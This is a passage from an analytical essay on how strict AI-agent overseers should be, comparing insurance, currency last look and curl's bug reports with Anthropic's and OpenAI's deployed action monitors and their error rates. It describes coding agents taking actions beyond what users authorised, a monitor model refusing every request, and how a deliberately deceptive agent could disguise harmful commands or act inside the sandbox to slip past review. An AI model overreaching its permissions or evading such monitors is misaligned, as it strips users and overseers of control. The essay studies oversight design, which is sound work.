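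Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers may also have become more lenient after 50 harmless requests, as the identity-document checkers did when fakes were rare. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Inattention, unlike leniency, weakens the ability to tell good commands from bad. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to report how often testers rejected ordinary commands at each stage.

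Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for either people or the monitor, and an overseer that blocked everything would have stopped 100% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic says people now reject 3% of permission requests in ordinary use. If that is their false rejection rate and they catch 13.6% of bad commands, then with V = 1, L = 50 and 1% of commands bad, their net gain is roughly 5,280 per 10,000 commands. A monitor that catches 89% of bad commands does better if it wrongly blocks fewer than about 41% of good ones. If only 0.1% of commands were bad, that limit would fall to about 7%. The monitor's advantage is therefore fairly safe when bad commands are common, but when they are rare it depends on the monitor's unreported false rejection rate.

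Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The testers also had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs, which probably made them less careful than real users, although they knew somebody was evaluating them. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 800 commands to 6. The choice of commands could matter more, because a monitor built to block destructive actions will do well on a test made up of clearly destructive ones.

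The trial also provides little evidence about an agent that exploits what it knows. The researchers only changed the text that testers saw, so the agent didn't choose the dangerous command, disguise it or argue for it. The 13.6% measures whether people notice an obvious danger among routine requests. Both people and the monitor would probably catch fewer dangerous commands if an agent disguised them as routine.

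Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept approving commands by hand may have done so because their work was riskier. The flagged sessions also may not represent the rest.

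Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. Some of those rejections must come from users who prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well users spot danger. It does suggest that people give more attention to an occasional question about the whole task than to a stream of questions about single commands. An overseer with limited attention might do better to review the plan and leave the individual commands to a monitor.

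## How insurers, currency dealers and software maintainers turn away informed applicants

Buyers in laboratory experiments can overpay for 30 rounds in a row, but a firm that keeps losing money to better informed customers eventually closes. Dealers and insurers therefore have strong reasons to set their margins well, and we can use their records to estimate roughly how cautious a less informed party should be. Software maintainers don't face the same risk of being driven out of business, but they judge AI-written proposals every day.

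### Measuring the part of a spread that covers informed trading

In *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, Glosten and Harris (1988) measured how much of a spread covers losses to informed customers. They used Glosten and Milgrom's observation that prices tend to bounce back after a trade if the dealer is only covering its costs, but not if the trade has changed the dealer's estimate of what the share is worth.

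The test was applied to 20 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, using about 800 trades in each from December 1981 onwards. The average charge for buying and then selling V thousand shares was 2(0.0242 + 0.0133V) dollars per share, where 0.0242 is the part that reverses and 0.0133V is the part due to information.

| Size of trade | Total charge per share | Part due to information | Information as a share of the total |
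|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | $0.075 | $0.027 | 35% |
| 10,000 shares | $0.31 | $0.27 | 85% |

The information part was positive for all 20 shares and statistically significant for 12. In a rougher analysis of 250 shares, it was positive for 222 and significant for 170. It was smaller for companies with many outside shareholders, who often trade for ordinary reasons, but it wasn't clearly larger where insiders owned more. Glosten and Harris suggest that dealers may need protection from skilled analysts more than from insiders. They also accept that other models might fit the data.

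Glosten and Harris found almost no sign of a fixed information charge on every trade, so small customers paid little for the risk that they knew something. Someone with valuable information usually wants to trade a lot, so a small order is weak evidence that the customer has any. By the same reasoning, an overseer has little reason to add a margin for commands that could gain an informed agent almost nothing. But it has to watch for splitting, because an agent could break a harmful change into small ones, as a trader can with a large order.

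### Why insurers refuse some people at any price

Insurers often refuse applicants instead of charging them more. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) reports that the four largest American health insurers turned down one in seven applications for individual cover between 2007 and 2009. Between 12% and 23% of 65-year-olds had health conditions that would disqualify them from long-term care insurance.

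High risk alone doesn't explain why these insurers refuse some applicants, because regulation generally lets them charge risky people more. The people they refuse also aren't certain to claim. In Hendren's data, only 22.5% of the people long-term care insurers would reject entered a nursing home within five years.

Hendren's explanation is that people with serious conditions know things about their own risk that an insurer can't check. A woman who has had a stroke knows whether her children will look after her and how hard she will work at physiotherapy. An insurer that offered cover to all stroke patients would attract mainly those who expected to need it. His condition for a market to fail completely takes four steps:

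1. Let p be a person's chance of suffering the loss. At a fair price, she gives up p/(1 − p) dollars if the loss doesn't happen for each dollar she receives if it does.
2. Any contract she wants will also attract everyone with a higher chance. The insurer must therefore charge for the average chance in that whole group, A, which makes the price A/(1 − A).
3. Dividing the second price by the first gives the markup she faces for being grouped with worse risks.
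4. If that markup is at least as large as people are willing to pay at every value of p, the insurer can't profitably sell any contract, or any menu of contracts.

Suppose people's chances of a loss are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone with a chance of 0.5 shares a group with people at equal or higher risk, whose average chance is 0.75, so she must pay $3 where the fair price is $1. Someone with a chance of 0.9 must pay $19 where the fair price is $9. The price never falls below twice the fair one, so the market can exist only if somebody will pay more than double. Hendren calls the smallest such markup the implicit tax that private information imposes.

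### Separating private knowledge from ordinary high risk

Hendren tested whether rejected people know more by using a survey that followed older Americans from 1993 to 2008. It asked them to estimate their chances of entering a nursing home, of having health problems that limited their work, or of living to a certain age. Later interviews recorded what happened. He used insurers' confidential underwriting guidelines to work out which respondents they would have rejected.

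Next he predicted each outcome from the information insurers use to set prices, and checked whether people's own estimates improved the prediction. If the rejected group were simply sicker, the insurers' information would already reflect that, and the estimates would add nothing.

The estimates did add information about the people insurers would reject. The table's "knowledge gap" is the average difference between a person's predicted risk and the average risk of people with higher predicted risk, counting only what their own estimates add to the prediction. It is a lower bound because survey answers are a crude measure of what people know, and many people answered 0, 50 or 100%.

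| Market | Knowledge gap, rejected | Knowledge gap, insurable | Implicit tax, rejected | Implicit tax, insurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 3.6 points | 0.5 points | 82% | 16% |
| Disability | 5.1 points | 2.4 points | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 5.9 points | 2.5 points | 42% | 35% |

Hendren found no statistically significant gaps for insurable people. He concludes that healthy people are much alike, while sick people differ in ways an insurer can't see.

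The evidence is strongest for long-term care insurance. Earlier research suggests that most 65-year-olds wouldn't pay a markup above 60% for it, so an implicit tax of 82% is enough to close the market. Estimates of the markup people would pay for disability cover run from 46% to 109%, and the implicit tax of 66% falls within that range. In life insurance, the difference between the two groups' taxes could be due to chance.

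Long-term care insurers also refuse everyone over 80, however healthy. Hendren found that at around that age, healthy people's own estimates of their risk of entering a nursing home begin to predict whether they will. In this respect, a healthy 81-year-old resembles a 70-year-old who has had a stroke.

Hendren's results also qualify the earlier evidence of favourable selection in long-term care insurance. Studies of buyers may have missed adverse selection because insurers had already refused the people with private knowledge. An overseer that audits only the commands it accepts could make the same mistake and conclude that its agents don't exploit what they know, because its screening has removed the cases where they do.

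An overseer could run Hendren's test on an AI agent. The overseer would record the agent's confidence in each command, leave it out of its decisions, and later check whether adding it to the monitor's score predicts outcomes better than the score alone. If it does for database commands but not for text edits, the agent has extra knowledge about databases, and the overseer should look for adverse selection there. Hendren's survey followed everyone, so it showed outcomes even for people who would have been refused. To get comparable data, the overseer would need to run some rejected commands in a safe copy of the project.

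An insurer can charge more to cover a known high risk, so it refuses applicants only when hidden differences between them would make it lose money at any price. An overseer that can only accept or reject cannot charge for risk, so it should reject a command with a high known risk even if the agent knows no more about it than the overseer does.

### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers' right to refuse a trade, called last look, comes closer to accepting or rejecting a command. A dealer shows a price, a customer asks to trade at it, and the dealer checks whether the market has moved before agreeing. In *Last look*, Oomen (2017) frames the dealer's problem as deciding how far the price must move before rejecting the request or offering a revised price.

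Currency dealers say they need last look, the right to reject a customer's order after it arrives, to protect themselves against latency arbitrage. In latency arbitrage, a fast trader sees a price change elsewhere and trades at a dealer's old price before the dealer can update it. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund and trades as a customer, agrees that the need is legitimate. But it adds in *The role of last look in foreign exchange markets* that last look leaves customers unsure whether their orders will go through.

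Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton (2019), in *Foreign exchange markets with last look*, model dealers who expect zero profit and recover their losses to fast traders from everyone else. With only one trading venue, the right to reject loss-making trades, known as last look, lets dealers quote narrower spreads. If there are two venues and only one allows last look, spreads there may be wider than at the other, so customers can't count on better prices in return for the risk of rejection.

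A made-up example shows who pays. Suppose a dealer receives 100 requests, 10 from fast traders who act only when the price has just moved 3 units in their favour and 90 from ordinary customers. The price happens to move 3 units after 8% of the ordinary customers' requests, half the time in each direction. The dealer needs 45 units to cover its running costs. A rejected ordinary customer trades at the new price instead, while a rejected fast trader gives up.

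| Dealer's rule | Quoted charge | Ordinary requests rejected | What ordinary customers pay on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.75 | 0% | 0.75 |
| Reject when the price has moved against the dealer | 0.38 | 4% | 0.50 |
| Reject when the price has moved in either direction | 0.50 | 8% | 0.50 |

Ordinary customers gain from last look here because they no longer pay for the fast traders' profits. But under the one-sided rule they pay more than the quoted charge, because the dealer keeps the trades where the price moved in its favor and rejects those where it moved in the customer's. The number of rejections is a poor guide to what they cost customers. The two-sided rule rejects twice as many ordinary requests, yet customers pay the same, because half of the rejected requests get a better price the second time.

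An overseer can easily end up with a one-sided rule. If developers judge a monitor only by the harm it lets through, its score leaves out the false rejections that users bear.

### Rules for a fair refusal

The longer a dealer waits before deciding whether to accept a trade, the more it learns at the customer's expense. XTX Markets, a dealer that has criticised the practice, points out that some dealers hold requests for an extra 200 milliseconds. The Full FX's *XTX Paper Takes Aim at “Invisible Tax” from Hold Times* reports that one exchange alone publishes about 50 price updates in that time. Each update helps the dealer predict whether the trade will be profitable.

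Under the FX Global Code, the industry's voluntary rulebook, a dealer should compare the request with the current price, not with a later price at a time it chooses. According to *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look*, the committee responsible for the code has clarified that dealers should add no extra waiting time. Its chair also said that they can't use the check to monitor how a client's trading affects the market. *Last Look in FX Trading* explains that under the code, dealers should also have controls over last look that match their disclosed terms. Many institutional dealers now decide as soon as a request arrives.

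An AI overseer usually has no reason to profit at the agent's expense, so waiting for more information is much less of a problem. For example, it might check again just before a deletion runs in case a colleague has started using the branch. Currency markets offer a more useful lesson in how to monitor rejections. The ECB presentation *The Role of Last Look* (2016) recommends monitoring whether the dealer's thresholds are symmetric and what the price does after a rejection. Currency prices continue to move in public, so a customer can calculate how much each refusal cost, but rejected commands leave no such record.

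### The curl project's flood of security reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers receive reports from people who believe they have found a security flaw, and have to decide which flaws are real. For years curl paid rewards for real ones. During 2025, false reports written with AI arrived in such numbers that the project ended the rewards at the end of January 2026.

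The maintainers had tried milder measures first. The news site LWN reports that they began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. The maintainers also banned users, who could open new accounts the next day, and tried public shaming, which helped a little.

This flood of reports was probably not adverse selection of the kind insurers face, because the senders had little idea whether their reports were right and the maintainers knew curl's code far better than the senders did. People sent reports anyway because doing so took almost no effort and might earn a reward.

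Whether a fee is the right remedy depends on whether senders know which of their reports are real. Suppose 5% of reports are real and the project charges a fee above 5% of the reward. Senders who know will hold back only the false reports, while those who don't will expect to lose money on every report and send none.

curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of what happened next.

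| Date in 2026 | Change at curl | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | Ends cash rewards and moves reports to GitHub | Far fewer at first |
| 1 March | Returns to its old reporting site, HackerOne, without rewards | About twice the 2025 rate, with 15–16% confirmed |
| July | Accepts no vulnerability reports | Seven in the first week after reopening, one confirmed |
| 26 October | Handles less serious reports in public | Over 90% of earlier reports would have qualified |
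| November | Sets a higher bar for minor flaws | Five of 45 findings from one AI scan confirmed |

By April, curl had stopped receiving junk reports. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that almost every report now involved AI, most were very good, and the share confirmed had matched or passed its 2024 level. Ending the rewards may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than curl's own rules.

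Reports kept increasing, and by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). The confirmed share was no lower than in 2024, so the number of real flaws reported had grown at least as fast as the number of reports. Maintainers were short of time, but tightening the acceptance threshold then would have turned away several times as many real flaws as in 2024.

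### What curl lost by closing for a month

The July closure was close to a test of the harm caused by refusing all reports. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records no emergencies, no complaints and only one report sent to his private address despite the closure. The maintainers rested, reviewed waiting code changes and worked on neglected parts of the project. No company bought a support contract out of worry, although paying customers could still get help.

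At one report a day with 15% confirmed, reports of about five real flaws would normally have arrived in July. The maintainers expected a backlog when they reopened, but Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counts only seven reports in the first week, roughly the usual rate. Some reporters may have waited longer, gone elsewhere or given up.

One quiet month is weak evidence about rare, serious flaws. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in a long time, which could in unlikely circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* recounts that the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had found the flaw at the start of July, the report would have gone unread for a month.

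### Useful reports with exaggerated claims

Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a problem, while over 90% of submissions turn out not to be highly serious. Their severity labels are therefore close to the cheap talk of an agent that always wants approval.

But a report with a false label can still be useful. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong and proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. A gatekeeper that discarded every report with an exaggerated label would have lost 36 useful bug reports along with the four useless ones.

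The 11% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15–16%, because curl's maintainers had begun to reject far-fetched flaws that they once accepted as minor. Stenberg defends the stricter standard partly by pointing to the work that each official vulnerability notice creates for others. Security teams around the world run checks and updates in response, so a false acceptance wastes far more time than the maintainers' alone.

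After a refusal, reporters can appeal to MITRE, which oversees the international list of vulnerabilities. One did so in February over a bug that curl considered too unlikely to matter, and MITRE sided with curl in June. An appeal to someone outside the project is one of the few ways to discover a false rejection, though this one took more than four months.

### When admitting to AI makes rejection likelier

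Hora (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 2,000 popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. The most common defences against poor AI submissions are to close them quickly, ban the users who send them and disallow fully autonomous agents.

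A blanket rule against AI would be a crude filter, because the name of the agent predicts whether a proposal will be accepted much better than the AI label does. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compares pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Projects accepted 85.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 82.6% of those from people, but about 55% of those from Devin and GitHub Copilot. Users may give different agents different work, so these rates don't rank the agents by quality.

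Asking contributors to disclose AI use can also backfire, as it did at curl. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) finds that projects merge undisclosed agent-written changes about as often as human ones, but merge disclosed ones 6 to 12 percentage points less often. The type of change doesn't explain the difference. If disclosed and undisclosed changes are equally good, projects turn away 6 to 12 good changes in every 100 from contributors who disclose AI use, which gives those contributors a reason to stop disclosing it.

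Distrust may not be the main cause, however. In a manual review of 60 refused agent changes, the researchers could find no reason for 27 of the refusals, and only four explicitly concerned the use of AI. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 1.8% of rejections to stated distrust of AI code and 12.3% to automatic closure after inactivity. Many proposals may have been refused because nobody had time to review them.

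*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also supports this. Among changes meant to make software faster, someone other than the author approved 35% of those written by agents and 53% of those written by people. Once approved, both kinds were merged about 95% of the time. Without that approval, projects still merged 61% of human changes, usually because the person who wrote the change merged it, but only 12% of agent changes. Part of the gap in acceptance therefore comes from who has permission to merge, not from the quality of the changes.

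### Limiting how much each person can submit

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, chose a limit that requires no judgement of quality. Since October 2026 each submitter can post only two papers a month. As with a cap on an agent's submissions, authors who know which of their papers are best will send those, which produces some favourable selection.

The limit also delays good papers by prolific researchers, and it doesn't stop many people from each sending one weak paper. A quota on AI agents would be easier to evade, because an agent can start a new session more easily than a researcher can find another submitter.

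## What deployed AI monitors reject and what it costs

A coding agent can ask its user for approval hundreds of times a day, so the companies that make these agents have begun to hand the decision to a second AI model. Anthropic's auto mode does this for Claude Code, and OpenAI's Auto-review does it for Codex. Both companies report how often their monitor blocks harmless actions and how often it misses dangerous ones. Anthropic also reports both error rates for a stricter version of its monitor, which is enough to calculate when the extra strictness would be worthwhile.

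The companies chose these tests and graded the results themselves. Independent tests exist, but they are small and use unusually difficult cases.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code now start in it by default. Many actions never reach the monitor. Anthropic describes the process in four steps:

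1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with any narrow types of command that the user has approved in advance.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those later.
3. The monitor checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
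4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reads the same material, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.

Auto mode has different thresholds for different kinds of action. Its monitor blocks more than twenty kinds by default, such as irreversible deletions and changes that disable logging. A user can override most of these rules by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, a request to clean up a project doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. No request can override the rules in a stricter category, which includes sending private data outside the organisation.

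### What the monitor isn't allowed to read

The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the monitor's input.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming, perhaps without evidence, that it created the files it wants to delete. Anthropic removes the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate scanner checks for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

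In Anthropic's tests, letting the monitor also read the explanations and results made it worse at catching a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it could read only the commands, it missed the fewest of these actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the monitor has less information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has widened the information gap on purpose because it expects misleading information to harm the monitor's decisions more than missing information would.

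A monitor can also get facts from a source other than the agent. Anthropic now tells its monitor whether a project is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts narrow the information gap between the monitor and the agent without letting the agent argue for its action.

### Two thresholds for the same monitor

Anthropic measured the errors of the strict first stage alone and of both stages together. It measured false rejections on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and false acceptances on 52 real overreaching actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

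| Version of the monitor | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and take 10,000 actions. Whether the stricter version is worthwhile follows in three steps:

1. Of the 9,990 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 849, while both stages together block 40. The stricter version therefore adds about 809 false rejections.
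2. Of the 10 dangerous actions, the first stage alone would miss 0.66 on average, while both stages together miss 1.7. The stricter version therefore prevents 1.04 false acceptances.
3. Dividing 809 by 1.04 gives 778. The stricter version is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does about 780 times as much damage as a false rejection.

That ratio falls to about 77 if one action in 100 is dangerous, and rises to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is. For the branch deletions, where L was 50 times V and 1% of commands were bad, the more lenient version has a net gain of about 9,010 per 10,000 commands, compared with about 8,730 for the stricter one. The stricter version makes more sense for a live customer database, because losing the database could easily do more harm than wrongly blocking thousands of commands.

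The 780 is rough because it depends on very few cases. The gap between 6.6% and 17% amounts to about five of the 52 overreaching actions. A gap of three actions would make the ratio about 1,400, and a gap of eight would make it about 530. The 17% could plausibly be anything from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Unnoticed actions may be harder for a monitor to catch too.

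The second stage makes the monitor better at telling good actions from bad. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the first stage's error rates correspond to a distance d of about 2.9 between good and bad actions. Relaxing the first stage's cutoff could also cut false rejections to 0.4%, but the monitor would then miss about 41% of overreaching actions. The two stages together miss 17% at the same false rejection rate, which corresponds to a d of about 3.6. The second stage is a form of inspection reserved for doubtful cases. It reasons about the flagged actions and clears 95% of the false alarms but only 11% of the correct flags.

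In most of the remaining misses it examined, Anthropic found that the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the monitor treated the request as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

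### Why a wrongly blocked action is usually a small loss

A false rejection rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session contains many checks. If the monitor checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks at least one is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 0.55

If every block ended the session, the monitor would cut short more than half of these sessions. Instead, Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and tells it to look for a safer approach, so a false rejection usually leads to a single retry.

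Claude Code stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total and asks the user to take over, or ends the session if no user is present. With the first stage alone, a session with 200 checks of harmless actions would contain 17 false rejections on average, and about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of 20.

Retries strengthen the case for a strict threshold. If the agent's alternative still delivers 80% of V, as in the earlier example, a false rejection loses only 0.2, so an L of 50 is 250 times as large. The stricter version requires a ratio of 77 if one action in 100 is dangerous and 780 if one in 1,000 is, so a ratio of 250 justifies it only in the first case. If the alternative delivers 95% of V, the ratio is 1,000 and the stricter version is worthwhile in both cases. These results hold only while the agent can find an alternative and doesn't reach the limit on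 blocks.

Retries also give a dangerous command more chances to pass. At a miss rate of 17%, a command tried three times would pass at least once 43% of the time if the checks were independent, though repeated checks by the same monitor rarely are.

False rejections aren't independent either. Anthropic advises users that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the monitor lacks information, such as the fact that a server belongs to the user's company. Because these rejections cluster, fewer than 55% of long sessions would contain one, but the affected sessions would contain several. The user can fix this by listing the trusted destinations once, without changing the threshold for everything else.

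The number of blocks alone doesn't show whether a monitor is useful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of containing a block. Gusto would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

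### How Auto-review decides

Codex normally runs in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks its access to the network. It acts without asking inside the sandbox but must request approval to act outside it. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that OpenAI separates acting from approving because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat approval as one more obstacle.

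OpenAI's reviewer sees much of what Anthropic hides from its monitor. According to *Auto-review*, it reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and their results, and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts but rarely does. This access narrows the information gap, but it also exposes the reviewer to whatever the agent or a web page has written.

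Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. Denials make up about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. The snapshot is only an illustration, since the proportions depend on the task and the user's sandbox setup.

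In a test on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, Auto-review also approved 99.1%. If the staff were always right, its false rejection rate would be 0.9%, but people who approve nearly everything are a poor standard, and some of those denials may have been correct. Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreaching and missed the other 9.7%.

The reviewer denied 99.3% of the artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the figure to 90.2%. The researchers say that the reviewer approved most of the missed cases because it judged the harm not serious enough to deny them, and that they often agreed with that judgment.

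These figures don't show which company has the better monitor. Auto-review missed a smaller share of overreaching actions than auto mode (9.7% versus 17%), but OpenAI used artificial examples and Anthropic used real ones. The false rejection rates also measure different things, because Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox.

After a denial, Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half of the time. It stops after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers this approval but may still refuse. These approvals give OpenAI a record of some probable false rejections, which most overseers lack.

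Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't designed to protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look routine, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it. The published error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well Auto-review would handle the kind of agent that would justify the widest margin.

### Newer tests by outside companies

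In August 2026, Anthropic published newer figures for auto mode, including the 89% block rate from the trial with 1,053 testers. The AI safety company Apollo Research also spent two weeks testing auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the project it protects, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

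Because the monitor received more information, this improvement may not have required more false rejections. But Anthropic gives no new false rejection rate, so the 0.4% from March may no longer hold.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no monitor, so nearly all of their protection came from the agents themselves. Without a monitor, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

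### When nobody has said what is allowed

Both products do much worse when the user's request is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left out which files, jobs or branches the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's permission. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the monitor never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks are so different.

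In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of both products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Codex's monitor missed 78 of 84 and blocked 12 of 116. Neither monitor was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

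The researchers then added one statement to each request that specified its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. They asked the monitors to judge the same actions again, with and without the statement.

| Product | Bad actions missed, vague request | Bad actions missed, limits stated | Good actions blocked, vague request | Good actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
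| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |

In the bell-curve model, adding the statement raised d from about zero to about 3.5 for Claude Code and 2.6 for Codex. This reduced both kinds of error, whereas widening the margin at a d of zero would have reduced one only by increasing the other.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, which also covered a third product, 132 broke a rule that only the user knew and that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The agents weren't exploiting private knowledge, so an overseer that responded to these errors by distrusting them would have misdiagnosed the problem.

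Yang and colleagues also made Claude Code's monitor stricter by accident when they replaced its model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false rejections on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Their study also gives some idea of what Anthropic loses by hiding command output from its monitor. In a common test with several models as the monitor, showing the output didn't help when the request was vague, but once the limits were clear, it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The miss rate fell most, from 60% to 4%, when the agent cancelled a job by its number, because the output of earlier commands showed whose job it was. The study didn't include attackers who plant instructions in the output, so it measures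 the loss from hiding it but not the benefit.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents proposed. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing the statement of what the user had consented to raised the share of Claude Code's runs that overreached from 0.0% to 17.1%. The harmful share therefore depends heavily on how users word their requests, and the 780-to-1 ratio changes with it.

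Clear limits didn't remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer classified 30 medium-risk actions as probably unauthorised by the user but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Weighing the possible damage is sensible when permission is uncertain, but a reviewer should reject any action the user has explicitly ruled out, however small the damage.

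### Users who leave strict modes

An overseer's threshold protects only those users who keep the overseer switched on. Claude Code's original rule, which asked the user about almost everything, was very strict on paper. In practice, Anthropic reports that users now approve 97% of requests, up from 93% in its March figures, and many have found ways to stop the questions:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Most of these rules are so broad that they allow practically anything, such as every command that runs a Python program.
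- 62% had switched off the checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

OpenAI saw the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python", and that other users switched to a mode with no sandbox.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that experienced users do so roughly twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some experienced users have therefore moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

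*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than trust in the agent. A tool that learned its threshold from such approvals would become more lenient even if the user's trust hadn't grown.

Even a modest loss of users can cancel the benefit of a stricter monitor. Suppose Anthropic used only the strict first stage, and the extra blocks led users to move a fraction x of all actions to a mode with no checks. The monitor would miss 6.6% of the dangerous actions it still saw and all of those it didn't see. If dangerous actions were equally common in both groups, the overall miss rate would be

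0.066 + 0.934x

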